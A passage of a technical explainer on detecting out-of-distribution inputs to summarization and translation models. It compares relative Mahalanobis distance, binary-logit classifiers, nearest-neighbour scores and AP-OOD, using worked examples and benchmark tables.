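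Ren, Fort and colleagues instead subtracted the distance to a background Gaussian, fitted to all the training data regardless of class. The class and background Gaussians are nearly identical in the uninformative directions, so those directions contribute little to the difference. This relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) separated the simulated groups perfectly. The idea came from the likelihood ratios of Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), who had found that a model of bacterial DNA gave high probability to unfamiliar sequences largely because of how many Gs and Cs they contained. They trained their background model on sequences from the training data with some letters randomly replaced, which preserved general statistics like these but destroyed much of the meaningful structure.

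Using RMD instead of MD often made less difference after the classifier was fine-tuned. For requests to a dialogue system, fine-tuning raised MD's AUROC from 0.755 to 0.979, slightly above RMD's 0.976. Ren, Fort and colleagues suggest that training on class labels removes many of the uninformative directions. Fine-tuning a summarizer involves no such labels, so more of those directions may remain.

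The 2021 recipe needs a change before it can work for summaries or translations. With only one class, the class Gaussian and the background Gaussian would be the same, and every input would have an RMD of zero. Ren and colleagues therefore fit the background Gaussian, with mean μ₀ and covariance S₀, to different data:

RMD(z) = MD(z; μ, S) − MD(z; μ₀, S₀).

They do this separately for inputs and outputs, which makes four Gaussians in all. For the summarizer, the embeddings come from these texts:

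| Gaussian | Texts |
|---|---|
| In-domain input | BBC articles from XSum |
| Background input | Web documents from C4, a large crawl of English web pages |
| In-domain output | The reference summaries of the BBC articles, written by people |
| Background output | The summarizer's own summaries of the C4 documents |

The decoder processes a reference summary as if the model had written it, which produces the summary's embedding. The Gaussians for summarization are fitted to 10,000 examples from each source, and those for translation to 100,000 from each. For translation, the background data are web sentences from the ParaCrawl collection.

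Ren and colleagues give two reasons for using the model's own outputs in the background. C4 has no reference summaries, and using generated ones means people don't have to write any. A summarizer working on unfamiliar web pages also tends to make the kind of mistakes the detector should catch. If the summarizer responds to many of those pages with a copyright notice, for instance, the notice will lie close to the background Gaussian, and its output RMD will be high.

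This choice mixes differences in topic and authorship, since the in-domain Gaussian represents human writing about BBC news and the background Gaussian represents machine writing about everything else. At test time, the summaries of BBC articles are also machine-written, which may raise their scores. This should affect the OOD summaries in much the same way, so the ranking could stay the same, but it is another reason not to rely too heavily on the exact value of an output score.

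### A worked example

Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates. The first tracks how conversational a text is, and the second tracks how many statistics it contains. In-domain texts have mean (0, 0) and variance 1 in both coordinates. Background texts have mean (3, 0), with variance 4 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The coordinates are uncorrelated.

The text at point A, (0, 3), is written like a typical news article but has an unusual number of statistics. The text at point B, (2.5, 0), has an ordinary number of statistics but is much more conversational.

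| Point | MD to in-domain | MD to background | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (0, 3) | 0² + 3² = 9 | 3²/4 + 3² = 11.25 | −2.25 |
| B = (2.5, 0) | 2.5² + 0² = 6.25 | 0.5²/4 + 0² = 0.06 | 6.19 |

A has the higher MD, but B has the higher RMD. The number of statistics in A would be equally unusual in either collection, so it adds 9 to both of A's distances, and the subtraction cancels the 9s. That leaves only the first coordinate, where A is exactly at the in-domain mean. B is 2.5 standard deviations from the in-domain mean but only a quarter of a standard deviation from the background mean, so it looks much more like general web text than like BBC news.

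The cancellation can also hide extreme inputs. If A moves to (0, 100), its MD rises to 10,000 but its RMD stays at −2.25. A text with that many numbers would be bizarre in any collection, yet RMD would still rate it as safely in-domain. A developer worried about such inputs could monitor MD alongside RMD.

### RMD as a likelihood ratio

The link to the 2019 likelihood ratios follows from the formula for a Gaussian. In d dimensions, the log-density at z is

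log p(z) = −(d/2) log 2π − ½ log |S| − ½ MD(z),

where |S| is the determinant of the covariance matrix, a measure of the overall volume that the cloud occupies. Subtract the same expression for the background, and the first term cancels:

log p_in(z) − log p_bg(z) = −½ RMD(z) + ½ log( |S₀| / |S| ).

The last term is the same for every text, so ranking texts by RMD gives the same order as ranking them by how much more likely they are under the background Gaussian than under the in-domain one. The term also doesn't affect AUROC, which depends only on ranking.

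The constant does matter for interpreting a single score. Ren and colleagues treat a negative RMD as relatively in-domain and a positive one as OOD. But the two likelihoods are equal when

RMD(z) = log( |S₀| / |S| ),

which is zero only if the determinants match. In the example, the determinants are 4 and 1, so the equal-likelihood point is log 4, or about 1.39. At the point (1, 0), both distances are 1 and RMD is zero, yet the in-domain density is twice the background density, because the background Gaussian spreads its probability over twice the width.

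The gap can be much larger with a realistic number of dimensions. If the background's standard deviation were 10% larger in each of 512 directions, the likelihoods would be equal at a score of 2 × 512 × log 1.1, or about 98. Zero is an arbitrary cut-off, so developers should choose the threshold using real scores.

### Using a classifier instead

With two collections of embeddings available, a developer can also train a classifier to tell them apart. Ren and colleagues use logistic regression, which learns a weight for each coordinate and computes

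logit(z) = β₀ + βᵀz.

Training raises this number for background texts and lowers it for in-domain ones. The number itself is the OOD score, called "binary logits". Converting it to a probability would squeeze the scores of all clearly unfamiliar texts into a narrow range just below 1.

RMD turns into a score of this kind under one condition. If the two collections are the same size, Bayes' rule makes the log-odds that a text comes from the background

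log p_bg(z) − log p_in(z) = ½ RMD(z) − ½ log( |S₀| / |S| ).

Now suppose the covariances are equal, so that S₀ = S. The determinant term disappears. Each distance also contains the term zᵀS⁻¹z, and these cancel as well, leaving

(μ₀ − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ z + ½( μᵀS⁻¹μ − μ₀ᵀS⁻¹μ₀ ).

This is a weight vector times z plus a constant, the same form as logistic regression. The weights may still differ, because logistic regression fits them to separate the two collections rather than computing them from means and covariances.

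When the covariances differ, the squared terms remain and RMD can represent curved boundaries. In the worked example, a text at (−4, 0) is far from the in-domain mean, on the side away from the background. With the original variances, its RMD is 16 − 12.25 = 3.75, which is above the equal-likelihood point, so the text counts as more likely under the background. If both background variances are 1 instead, RMD becomes a linear score, 6 times the first coordinate minus 9, which gives −33. A linear score keeps falling as a text moves away from the background, even when the text is already far from the training data.

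RMD's flexibility requires estimating about 264,000 parameters for its two Gaussians in 512 dimensions, compared with 513 for logistic regression. Logistic regression also makes no assumption about how either collection is distributed. But it learns only what distinguishes the two collections, and a feature that separates them well may not indicate how unusual a text is. Ren and colleagues found that RMD ordered shifts from near to far more clearly than logistic regression did.

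### Distance to the nearest training examples

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) compute an OOD score without using Gaussians. They scale every embedding to length 1, measure the straight-line distance from a new embedding to each training embedding, and use the k-th smallest distance as the score.

A value of k above 1 protects against odd training examples. If a training set of news articles accidentally included one chat log, other chat logs might have a very close nearest neighbour, but their fiftieth-nearest neighbour would still be a news article some distance away.

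The nearest-neighbour score doesn't need a covariance matrix or its inverse, and it doesn't assume that the training embeddings form a particular shape. The system must store those embeddings and search them for each new input, though Sun and colleagues note that approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of stored images. They compared the score with MD on an image classifier, using five collections of unfamiliar images. MD wrongly accepted fewer images from three of the collections, but it accepted 67.7% and 83.5% of the images from the other two, where the nearest-neighbour score accepted 18.5% and 47.8%. The nearest-neighbour score had the lower average error across the five collections.

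Ren and colleagues tried the nearest-neighbour method on text with k = 1,000, a value they took from the image work. They did not tune k because that would have required separate validation data, and they see RMD's lack of such settings as an advantage. RMD does require choosing a background corpus. The nearest-neighbour score does not subtract a background distance, so directions that carry no information about the domain still add to it, as they do with MD.

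### Tracing a score to individual sentences

A high score for a whole article doesn't show what is unusual about it. Ren and colleagues suggest removing one sentence at a time and computing the score again:

sentence score = OOD score of the article − OOD score without that sentence.

If an article scores 1.2 with a particular sentence and 0.4 without it, that sentence scores 0.8. A sentence with a positive score makes the article look less familiar, and one with a negative score makes it look more familiar. In a news article from the web that had tweets and emojis mixed into its text, the tweets had positive scores and the main text had negative ones. A developer could use such scores to clean up scraped articles before summarizing them.

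The procedure needs 41 runs through the encoder for an article with 40 sentences, because removing a sentence also changes the vectors of the words around it. The sentence scores also need not add up to the article's score. If an article contains ten similar tweets, removing any one of them leaves nine, so each may get a small score even though together they make the article unfamiliar. Ren and colleagues present the method as an exploration and show only one example, so its reliability is still uncertain.

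### What the scores depend on

MD can rank texts sensibly even if the embeddings are only roughly Gaussian, but large departures from that shape harm detection. Sun and colleagues ran a standard statistical test on their image classifier's embeddings, which rejected the Gaussian shape for each class. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) shows how this can spoil detection. In high dimensions, vectors drawn from a Gaussian should all have similar lengths. In several image models, the lengths varied far more than that, and MD rose and fell largely with length. Unfamiliar images with short embeddings, such as plain black squares, therefore got low distances and looked familiar.

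One of these models classified images more accurately than another (87.1% against 84.5%), but with MD it accepted 58.2% of unfamiliar images, while the less accurate model accepted 31.3%. Scaling all embeddings to length 1 before fitting the Gaussians improved detection in a test of 44 models. Both distances in RMD depend on the embedding's length, so subtracting one from the other may already cancel some of the effect of length.

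Text adds a complication of its own. An average over ten tokens varies more than an average over a thousand, so short texts may lie further from the mean simply because they are short. A single Gaussian also fits badly if the training data form several clusters. If sports reports lie on one side and political news on the other, the mean falls in the empty space between them, and a text that resembles neither can have a very small MD. (Averaging the tokens loses information too, which newer detectors try to recover.)

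The covariance matrix is hard to estimate because it has so many entries. PEGASUS-large has 1,024-dimensional embeddings, so the matrix has about 525,000 distinct entries to estimate from 10,000 articles. Errors matter most in the directions where the embeddings vary least, because inverting the matrix turns a small variance into a large weight. With fewer training examples than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse.

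A common remedy is shrinkage, which blends the estimated covariance matrix with a simpler one, such as one with equal variance in all directions, so that no direction has a variance close to zero. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) reports that shrinkage did especially well with only five or ten examples per class. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) describes another approach, which reduces the number of dimensions and then estimates the covariance in a way that resists outliers.

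Outliers in the training data can make a detector less sensitive if they resemble the inputs it should catch. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) shows how a few outlying points can stretch the covariance towards OOD inputs and reduce those inputs' Mahalanobis distance (MD). For example, if some BBC articles in the training set had a copyright notice in place of a summary, the output Gaussian would stretch towards copyright notices.

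RMD and binary logits also depend on the background corpus. Ren and colleagues aim to make it as general as possible and match its format to the task, using documents for the summarizer and sentences for the translator. Replacing the ParaCrawl sentences with C4 sentences changed most of their translation results only slightly. Hofmann and colleagues still class RMD and binary logits as supervised methods, because the background texts serve as examples of OOD text. They warn that such auxiliary data shapes the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text, which may end up in the wrong place if users send inputs quite unlike that data. If the background contained too much BBC-style news, the two Gaussians would overlap and leave little contrast to measure.

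Finally, building the detector requires the model's activations and a sample of its training data. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which describes a software library of uncertainty measures, rates MD and RMD as needing little computation and memory but lists both requirements. A service that returns only text doesn't provide activations, and general-purpose language models with secret training data don't provide the sample, as *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) points out. A company that has fine-tuned its own summarizer has both, but it must refit the Gaussians each time it retrains the model because retraining changes the embeddings.

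## How well did representation-based detection work on summarization and translation?

Ren and colleagues fitted their detectors to 10,000 examples each from XSum and C4 for summarization, and to 100,000 each from WMT15 and ParaCrawl for translation. They then scored the in-domain and OOD test examples and computed a separate AUROC for each OOD test set.

### Summarization

| Score | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit TIFU | ForumSum | SAMSum |
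|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input nearest neighbour | 0.887 | 0.743 | 0.944 | 0.961 | 0.955 |
| Input MD | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Input RMD | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Input binary logits | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Output nearest neighbour | 0.860 | 0.791 | 0.948 | 0.926 | 0.968 |
| Output MD | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Output RMD | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
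| Output binary logits | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

Every score in the table beats perplexity on every dataset, including CNN/Daily Mail, where perplexity did worse than chance. The far shifts were easy to detect. RMD scored at least 0.993 on all three, and even plain MD scored at least 0.97.

The methods differ much more on near shifts. With input embeddings, plain MD ranks a CNN or Daily Mail article above a BBC article in only 65% of pairs. Subtracting the background distance raises this to 83%. That gain of about 18 percentage points is slightly larger than the biggest one Ren, Fort and colleagues reported for their original RMD, about 15 points on bacterial DNA. Binary logits rank 99.7% of pairs correctly. With output embeddings, plain MD already ranks 94.4% correctly, so subtracting the background distance can't improve it much.

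The nearest-neighbour score is mostly worse than MD and RMD, as Ren and colleagues conclude, but it beats both on CNN/Daily Mail inputs. It does worse on Newsroom, even though Newsroom shares fewer word sequences with the BBC articles and should be easier to detect. This reversal fits Li and colleagues' argument that the best distance measure depends on the OOD data, which a developer doesn't have when choosing a measure.

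### Translation

| Test set | Input MD | Input RMD | Input binary logits | Output MD | Output RMD | Output binary logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| newstest2014 | 0.534 | 0.798 | 0.864 | 0.609 | 0.786 | 0.822 |
| newsdiscussdev2015 | 0.671 | 0.866 | 0.904 | 0.733 | 0.858 | 0.860 |
| newsdiscusstest2015 | 0.670 | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.739 | 0.861 | 0.865 |
| Law | 0.511 | 0.389 | 0.485 | 0.482 | 0.355 | 0.507 |
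| Medical | 0.704 | 0.840 | 0.813 | 0.784 | 0.845 | 0.783 |
| Koran | 0.737 | 0.957 | 0.963 | 0.838 | 0.939 | 0.942 |
| IT | 0.828 | 0.959 | 0.928 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.890 |
| Subtitles | 0.900 | 0.969 | 0.950 | 0.935 | 0.959 | 0.910 |
| MTNT | 0.668 | 0.943 | 0.963 | 0.794 | 0.922 | 0.931 |

Input RMD's AUROC ranges from 0.798 on newstest2014 to 0.969 on subtitles, excluding the law set, whose vocabulary is close to the training data. Subtracting the background distance helps a great deal here, raising the AUROC on the Reddit comments in MTNT from 0.668 to 0.943.

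Detection tends to be better on test sets that share less vocabulary with the training data. The Koran, subtitles and MTNT share the least, and input RMD has an AUROC above 0.94 on all of them. Its AUROC is between 0.79 and 0.87 on the medical set and the three WMT sets, which share more. The IT result is harder to explain, because IT text overlaps almost as much as medical text but has an AUROC of 0.959.

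Binary logits no longer have a clear lead. With input embeddings, RMD beats them on medical text, IT and subtitles.

### Input or output embeddings?

Ren and colleagues observe that output scores work better for summarization and input scores for translation. The tables support a narrower claim. For summarization, outputs do better mainly on the near shifts, and on CNN/Daily Mail binary logits do slightly better with inputs. For translation, input RMD beats output RMD on eight of the nine sets, but the gap is never more than 0.034. With plain MD, outputs do better on every set except law.

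The paper suggests that the summarization result may arise because bad summaries, such as repeated or irrelevant text, look very different from the human-written reference summaries used to fit the output Gaussian. The copyright notices fit this explanation well.

This conjecture probably isn't the whole explanation. Raters scored the CNN/Daily Mail summaries only a little below the BBC ones, so most weren't badly broken. Yet output RMD ranked them as more out-of-distribution than BBC summaries in 96% of pairs. Names, subjects or phrasing carried over from the articles may also have made the summaries differ from the training data.

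Ren and colleagues don't explain the translation result. One possibility is that a translation keeps nearly all the content of its source, so the output embedding adds little to what the input embedding already contains. The difference may also be too small to need explaining. When Hofmann and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026, output RMD again did much better than input RMD on CNN/Daily Mail, but the two performed almost equally well on translation.

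### Why binary logits can win on AUROC but blur near and far shifts

There is a theoretical reason to expect a classifier to do well on AUROC. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) derives it from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. Suppose a detector may wrongly reject a fixed share of in-domain texts. The detector that then misses the fewest OOD texts is one that puts a threshold on the likelihood ratio

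p_out(x) / p_in(x).

Because this holds for any fixed share, the likelihood ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC.

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) points out that an ideal classifier trained to separate two collections ranks inputs in the same order as the ratio of their likelihoods under the two collections. Logistic regression approximates this ratio directly if a linear score is flexible enough. RMD approximates it with two Gaussians, which may fit the embeddings poorly.

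But the guarantee covers only the OOD distribution in the ratio, which for Ren and colleagues' summarizer is general web text rather than CNN articles. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that a classifier trained to distinguish small photographs from copies with 10% of their pixels altered struggled to detect several other kinds of unfamiliar image. Likelihood ratios computed from image models had the same problem.

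AUROC also doesn't measure how a detector ranks the OOD datasets relative to each other. When Ren and colleagues plotted the results, the RMD scores for the CNN/Daily Mail and Newsroom articles fell between those for the BBC articles and the far-shift texts. With binary logits, the near-shift and far-shift scores largely overlapped.

They don't trace the cause of this overlap, but an invented example shows how it could arise. Suppose each text has two coordinates. The first measures how far the text departs from BBC house style, with a mean of 0 for BBC articles, a mean of 4 for web documents, and a variance of 1 for both. The second measures how conversational the text is. Its mean is 0 for both collections, but its variance is 1 for BBC articles and 9 for web documents, because the web contains both chattier and stiffer writing.

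| Text | Position | Binary logit | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical BBC article | (0, 0) | −8 | −16 |
| CNN article | (4, 1) | 8 | 16.9 |
| Chat log | (4, 6) | 8 | 48 |

Logistic regression gives the second coordinate no weight, because a positive weight would help it recognise chatty web pages but hurt it equally on stiff ones. The CNN article and the chat log therefore get the same logit. RMD uses the difference in spread, so it gives the chat log a much higher score. Both methods separate these two unfamiliar texts from the typical BBC article.

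The overlap matters little to a developer who wants to reject everything except BBC-style news. But a developer might well want to show summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and withhold those of chat dialogues, since raters scored the news summaries far higher. With binary logits, a threshold loose enough to accept most of the news articles would also accept many of the chats. RMD makes it easier to set a threshold between the two, and Ren and colleagues found that it also tracked human ratings more closely. These advantages may justify a small loss in AUROC.

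### Changing the background corpus

Ren and colleagues tested how much the translation detector depends on its background data by replacing the ParaCrawl sentences with sentences from C4. These are the AUROCs for the input scores:

| Test set | RMD, ParaCrawl | RMD, C4 | Binary logits, ParaCrawl | Binary logits, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| newstest2014 | 0.798 | 0.833 | 0.864 | 0.848 |
| newsdiscussdev2015 | 0.866 | 0.916 | 0.904 | 0.916 |
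| newsdiscusstest2015 | 0.863 | 0.911 | 0.904 | 0.916 |
| Law | 0.389 | 0.269 | 0.485 | 0.285 |
| Medical | 0.840 | 0.811 | 0.813 | 0.808 |
| Koran | 0.957 | 0.954 | 0.963 | 0.944 |
| IT | 0.959 | 0.924 | 0.928 | 0.918 |
| Subtitles | 0.969 | 0.985 | 0.950 | 0.987 |
| MTNT | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.963 | 0.976 |

Apart from law, no result in the table changes by more than 0.05, and RMD with either background still beats plain MD on every other dataset. Ren and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to the choice of background. They also report that both backgrounds rank the datasets in the same order of unfamiliarity, but the AUROC rankings differ slightly. With RMD, newstest2014 and medical text swap places, and IT falls from second most detectable to fourth.

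The test is also fairly easy to pass, because ParaCrawl and C4 are both large, general collections of web text. The result gives some assurance that developers needn't worry much about which web crawl to use. A narrow background, such as only news or only patents, could behave very differently. Ren and colleagues report no equivalent test for the summarizer, whose near-shift results seem more likely to depend on what the background contains.

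### Does the detector recognise the subject or the source?

Each OOD test set is an entire dataset with its own origin, layout and typical length, so a detector could succeed by recognising those features. For example, two of the six CNN and Daily Mail articles that Ren and colleagues reproduce contain the words "Scroll down for video". The datasets also cover different periods. The BBC articles in XSum date from 2010 to 2017, while Newsroom goes back to 1998, according to *PEGASUS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the summarizer's design.

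Differences between datasets can be very easy to spot. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, trained a simple classifier on word counts, using labelled examples from both datasets in each pair. On 12 pairs that differed mainly in style or domain, its AUROC was between 0.967 and 1.000. It perfectly separated two collections of film reviews that differ in length. When both halves of a pair came from HuffPost and differed only in news category, the AUROC was just 0.720. (Subject can be an easy clue too, since the classifier reached 0.996 on Wikipedia entries about different kinds of things.)

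Some of the clues are too subtle for people to notice. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) compared C4 with FineWeb, another dataset filtered from the same public web archive. Two machine learning researchers who had studied examples of each could tell them apart 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A small language model trained for the task was right 88% of the time. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and other formatting, the model's accuracy fell to 72%, so much of its success, but not all, came from formatting.

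Both experiments gave the classifier labelled examples from each collection, whereas Ren and colleagues' detectors had no labelled CNN or Daily Mail articles to learn from. The experiments therefore show that texts contain many clues to their source, but not that RMD or binary logits rely on those clues. A more direct test would strip the formatting from every dataset before scoring it, or compare articles on different subjects from a single publisher, but Ren and colleagues report neither.

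Detecting style can help, because stray captions and tweets can lead to a bad summary. But a detector that relied on layout could reject an ordinary BBC article pasted in an unusual format, or accept a strange text laid out like BBC news.

The background corpus, C4, raises a related problem for binary logits. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found the New York Times, the Los Angeles Times and Al Jazeera among C4's 25 largest sources. The classifier therefore probably learned from other publishers' news labelled as background, and Ren and colleagues then tested it on more such news. This may partly explain why it did so well on CNN/Daily Mail.

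Exact copies of test articles are unlikely to be the explanation. C4 has 365 million documents, so a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1 in 36,500 chance of including any particular one. C4 also overlaps with the in-domain data. Dodge and colleagues found 15.5% of XSum's test summaries word for word in C4, so the background includes some BBC news. If this has any effect, it should make separation harder.

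C4 probably contains little text that resembles the chat dialogues in SAMSum, because its creators removed lines without closing punctuation and pages with fewer than five sentences. Binary logits still scored 0.998 on those dialogues, so the classifier can detect some text unlike its background examples. But plain input MD, which uses no background examples, scored 0.995. A harder test would use text that is close to BBC news but unlike anything common in C4, and none of the five OOD datasets clearly fits that description.

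The summarizer's tests also include no contracts, scientific papers or emails. Hofmann and colleagues caution that it is unclear how well a detector's results on particular datasets predict its general performance, because so many plausible kinds of unfamiliar input remain untested.

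## Do the results hold up, and do newer detectors do better?

Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, tested embedding distances on different models and datasets. They say they were the first to apply such methods to models that turn one text into another, so they probably didn't know of Ren and colleagues' work. They compared the Mahalanobis distance (MD) with ensembles of five models, but didn't test the relative version (RMD).

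For translation, they fine-tuned mBART, a multilingual model with 611 million parameters, separately on English-German and English-Russian sentence pairs. For summarization, they fine-tuned BART, which has 139 million parameters, on four collections in turn: BBC news, emails with their subject lines, film reviews, and arguments from debates. The unfamiliar inputs were texts from other sources, French sentences, or in-domain texts with shuffled tokens.

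They also tested robust density estimation (RDE), the variant of MD. RDE drops the directions in which the training embeddings vary least, then estimates the covariance in a way that resists outliers.

The table gives AUROCs for some of their tests, with MD and RDE computed from input embeddings. The ensemble column shows the best of 14 ensemble scores on each test, which overstates how well ensembles would do in practice, since a developer would have to choose one score in advance.

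| Training data | Unfamiliar input | Token probability | Best ensemble score | MD | RDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-German | Shuffled tokens | 0.58 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| English-German | French | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| English-German | Audiobook transcripts | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| English-German | Reddit comments | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| English-Russian | Shuffled tokens | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
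| English-Russian | French | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| English-Russian | Audiobook transcripts | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| English-Russian | Reddit comments | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| BBC news | Debate arguments | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| BBC news | Film reviews | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Film reviews | BBC news | 0.23 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

MD beats every ensemble score on the English-German tests. On three of the four English-Russian tests, it loses to the best ensemble score and also to a single model's token probabilities, which take almost no computation. Vazhentsev and colleagues write that MD outperformed all the ensembles on the audiobook transcripts for both language pairs, but their English-Russian figures are 0.86 for MD and 0.97 for the best ensemble.

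Copying appears again in the French results, where the English-German model returned the sentence "Son côté humain est ressorti" unchanged. On a scale from 0 to 1, its uncertainty was 0.05 by token probabilities and 0.97 by MD. The English-Russian model may have copied less because its output uses a different alphabet, which would help explain why token probabilities worked so much better for that model.

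RDE is less reliable than MD. It did very well on some English-Russian tests but poorly with the BBC summarizer, where ordinary MD was much better. RDE may discard directions that would have revealed the unfamiliar text.

One reason to prefer MD over ensembles is that it is faster. In one English-German test, a single model took 834 seconds to generate its translations, and computing MD added about 152 seconds. The ensemble took 9,533 seconds in total.

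MD also did well in question answering, although "in-domain" had a looser meaning there because Vazhentsev and colleagues used an existing question-answering model, T5, without fine-tuning it on their questions. When they fitted the Gaussian to one collection of English questions, MD scored 1.00 on Russian questions, 0.95 on shuffled ones and 0.87 on a different English collection. Token probabilities scored 0.41, 0.41 and 0.62 on the same three sets.

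Most of these shifts are large. The audiobook transcripts, for instance, are in capital letters, which a very simple program could detect. None of the tests resembles the shift from one news publisher to another, which was the difficult case for plain MD in Ren and colleagues' experiments. The Reddit comments are probably the closest, and MD detected them only moderately well.

### A detector that learns how to combine tokens

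Both groups represented each text by the average of its token vectors. Vazhentsev and colleagues also tried taking the largest value of each coordinate across the tokens. This lowered the AUROC on Reddit comments from 0.72 to 0.56 with the English-Russian model's input embeddings, but raised the AUROC on audiobook transcripts from 0.94 to 0.99 with the English-German model's output embeddings. The best way to combine the token vectors therefore varies, which is a reason to learn it from the data.

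AP-OOD (Hofmann et al., ICLR 2026) does this with attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights depend on the tokens. Hofmann and colleagues use a toy example to show what a plain average can miss. Each text has two tokens, represented as points in two dimensions. In-domain texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while OOD texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Every text averages to roughly (0, 0), so MD cannot tell the two kinds of text apart, even though they have no tokens in common.

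To fix this, they start by rewriting MD as a sum over directions. For an average embedding z, a training mean μ and D dimensions,

MD(z) = Σⱼ (wⱼᵀz − wⱼᵀμ)², for j = 1 to D.

Each wⱼ can be a unit vector along one of the main axes of the training cloud, divided by the standard deviation along that axis. The product wⱼᵀz is then the text's position on that axis in standard deviations, and the inverse covariance is S⁻¹ = Σⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ.

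AP-OOD keeps this sum but replaces the plain average with a different weighted average for each direction. For a text with token vectors h₁ to h_L, the weight of token i is

aᵢ = exp(β wᵀhᵢ) / Σₖ exp(β wᵀhₖ),

and the pooled vector is Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ. Tokens that lie further along w get more weight. The inverse temperature β controls how strongly the weights favour them. AP-OOD pools the training data in the same way, treating all the training texts as one very long text. If pⱼ is the pooled vector for a new text and mⱼ is the one for the training data, the distance is

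d² = Σⱼ (wⱼᵀpⱼ − wⱼᵀmⱼ)², for j = 1 to M.

The toy case shows the effect. Take a single direction w = (1, 1), and ignore the small random variation in the tokens.

| Text | wᵀh for its two tokens | Weights at β = 1 | Pooled position at β = 1 | Pooled position at β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 2 and −2 | 0.982 and 0.018 | 1.93 | 0 |
| OOD | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The training data also pools to 1.93 at β = 1, so an in-domain text has a distance of 0 and an OOD text has a distance of 1.93², or about 3.7. At β = 0, both distances are 0. (In their own run of the toy case, Hofmann and colleagues based the weights on distances between points, which works better in two dimensions. The trained detector separated the two groups perfectly.)

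The last column shows how AP-OOD can reduce to MD. When β is 0, every exponential equals 1, so each of the L tokens gets a weight of 1/L and pⱼ is the plain average z. If all training texts also have the same length, mⱼ is the plain training mean μ. If, in addition, M = D and the directions wⱼ are those from the earlier formula, d² equals MD.

### How AP-OOD learns its directions

MD gets its directions from the covariance matrix, but AP-OOD has to learn them. It adjusts them to minimise the loss

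(1/N) Σᵢ d²(text i) − Σⱼ log ‖wⱼ‖²,

where N is the number of training texts and ‖wⱼ‖ is the length of wⱼ. The first term pulls the training texts close to the pooled training data. On its own, it would shrink every wⱼ to zero, which would make every distance zero. The second term prevents this, because −log ‖wⱼ‖² grows without limit as wⱼ shrinks.

Suppose β = 0, the training embeddings have variance σ² along some direction, and w points in that direction with length c. Then w contributes c²σ² − log c² to the loss. This is smallest when c = 1/σ, which is the same scaling as in MD.

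The equivalence holds for the distance formula, but minimizing the loss at β = 0 doesn't produce MD's full set of directions. At its best length, each wⱼ contributes 1 + log σ² to the loss, which is lowest in the direction where the training embeddings vary least. The loss doesn't keep the wⱼ apart, so at β = 0 they should all drift towards that direction. This may be why AP-OOD did worse than MD when Hofmann and colleagues trained it with β = 0. Its mean FPR95 on summarization inputs was 58.64%, compared with 39.69% for MD.

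In the full method, each direction becomes a "head" with several weight vectors, so one head can respond to several patterns. Hofmann and colleagues chose the number of heads to give AP-OOD as many parameters as MD's covariance matrix, so its advantage over MD in the main comparison doesn't come from having more parameters. AP-OOD trains on 100,000 in-domain examples while the summarizer stays fixed.

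AP-OOD can also learn from auxiliary data, meaning texts that stand in for OOD inputs. In this version, exp(−d²) serves as the probability that a text is in-domain. In-domain texts still add d² to the loss, while each auxiliary text adds

−λ log(1 − exp(−d²)),

where λ sets how much the auxiliary texts count. With λ = 1, an auxiliary text at d² = 0.1 adds 2.35, and one at d² = 3 adds only 0.05. Training therefore pushes auxiliary texts away until they are clearly separate, then largely stops moving them.

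### How much better is it?

Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on the XSum summarizer, with CNN/Daily Mail, Newsroom, Reddit TIFU and SAMSum as the unfamiliar data. The strongest earlier method without auxiliary data was Deep SVDD, which trains a small network to pack the training embeddings into a small sphere and scores a text by its distance from the centre. The table gives FPR95 for input embeddings as percentages, where lower is better.

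| Score | Auxiliary texts in training | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit TIFU | SAMSum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD | none | 92.16 | 64.02 | 2.43 | 0.17 | 39.69 |
| Deep SVDD | none | 74.20 | 36.05 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 27.84 |
| AP-OOD | none | 12.88 | 5.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.67 |
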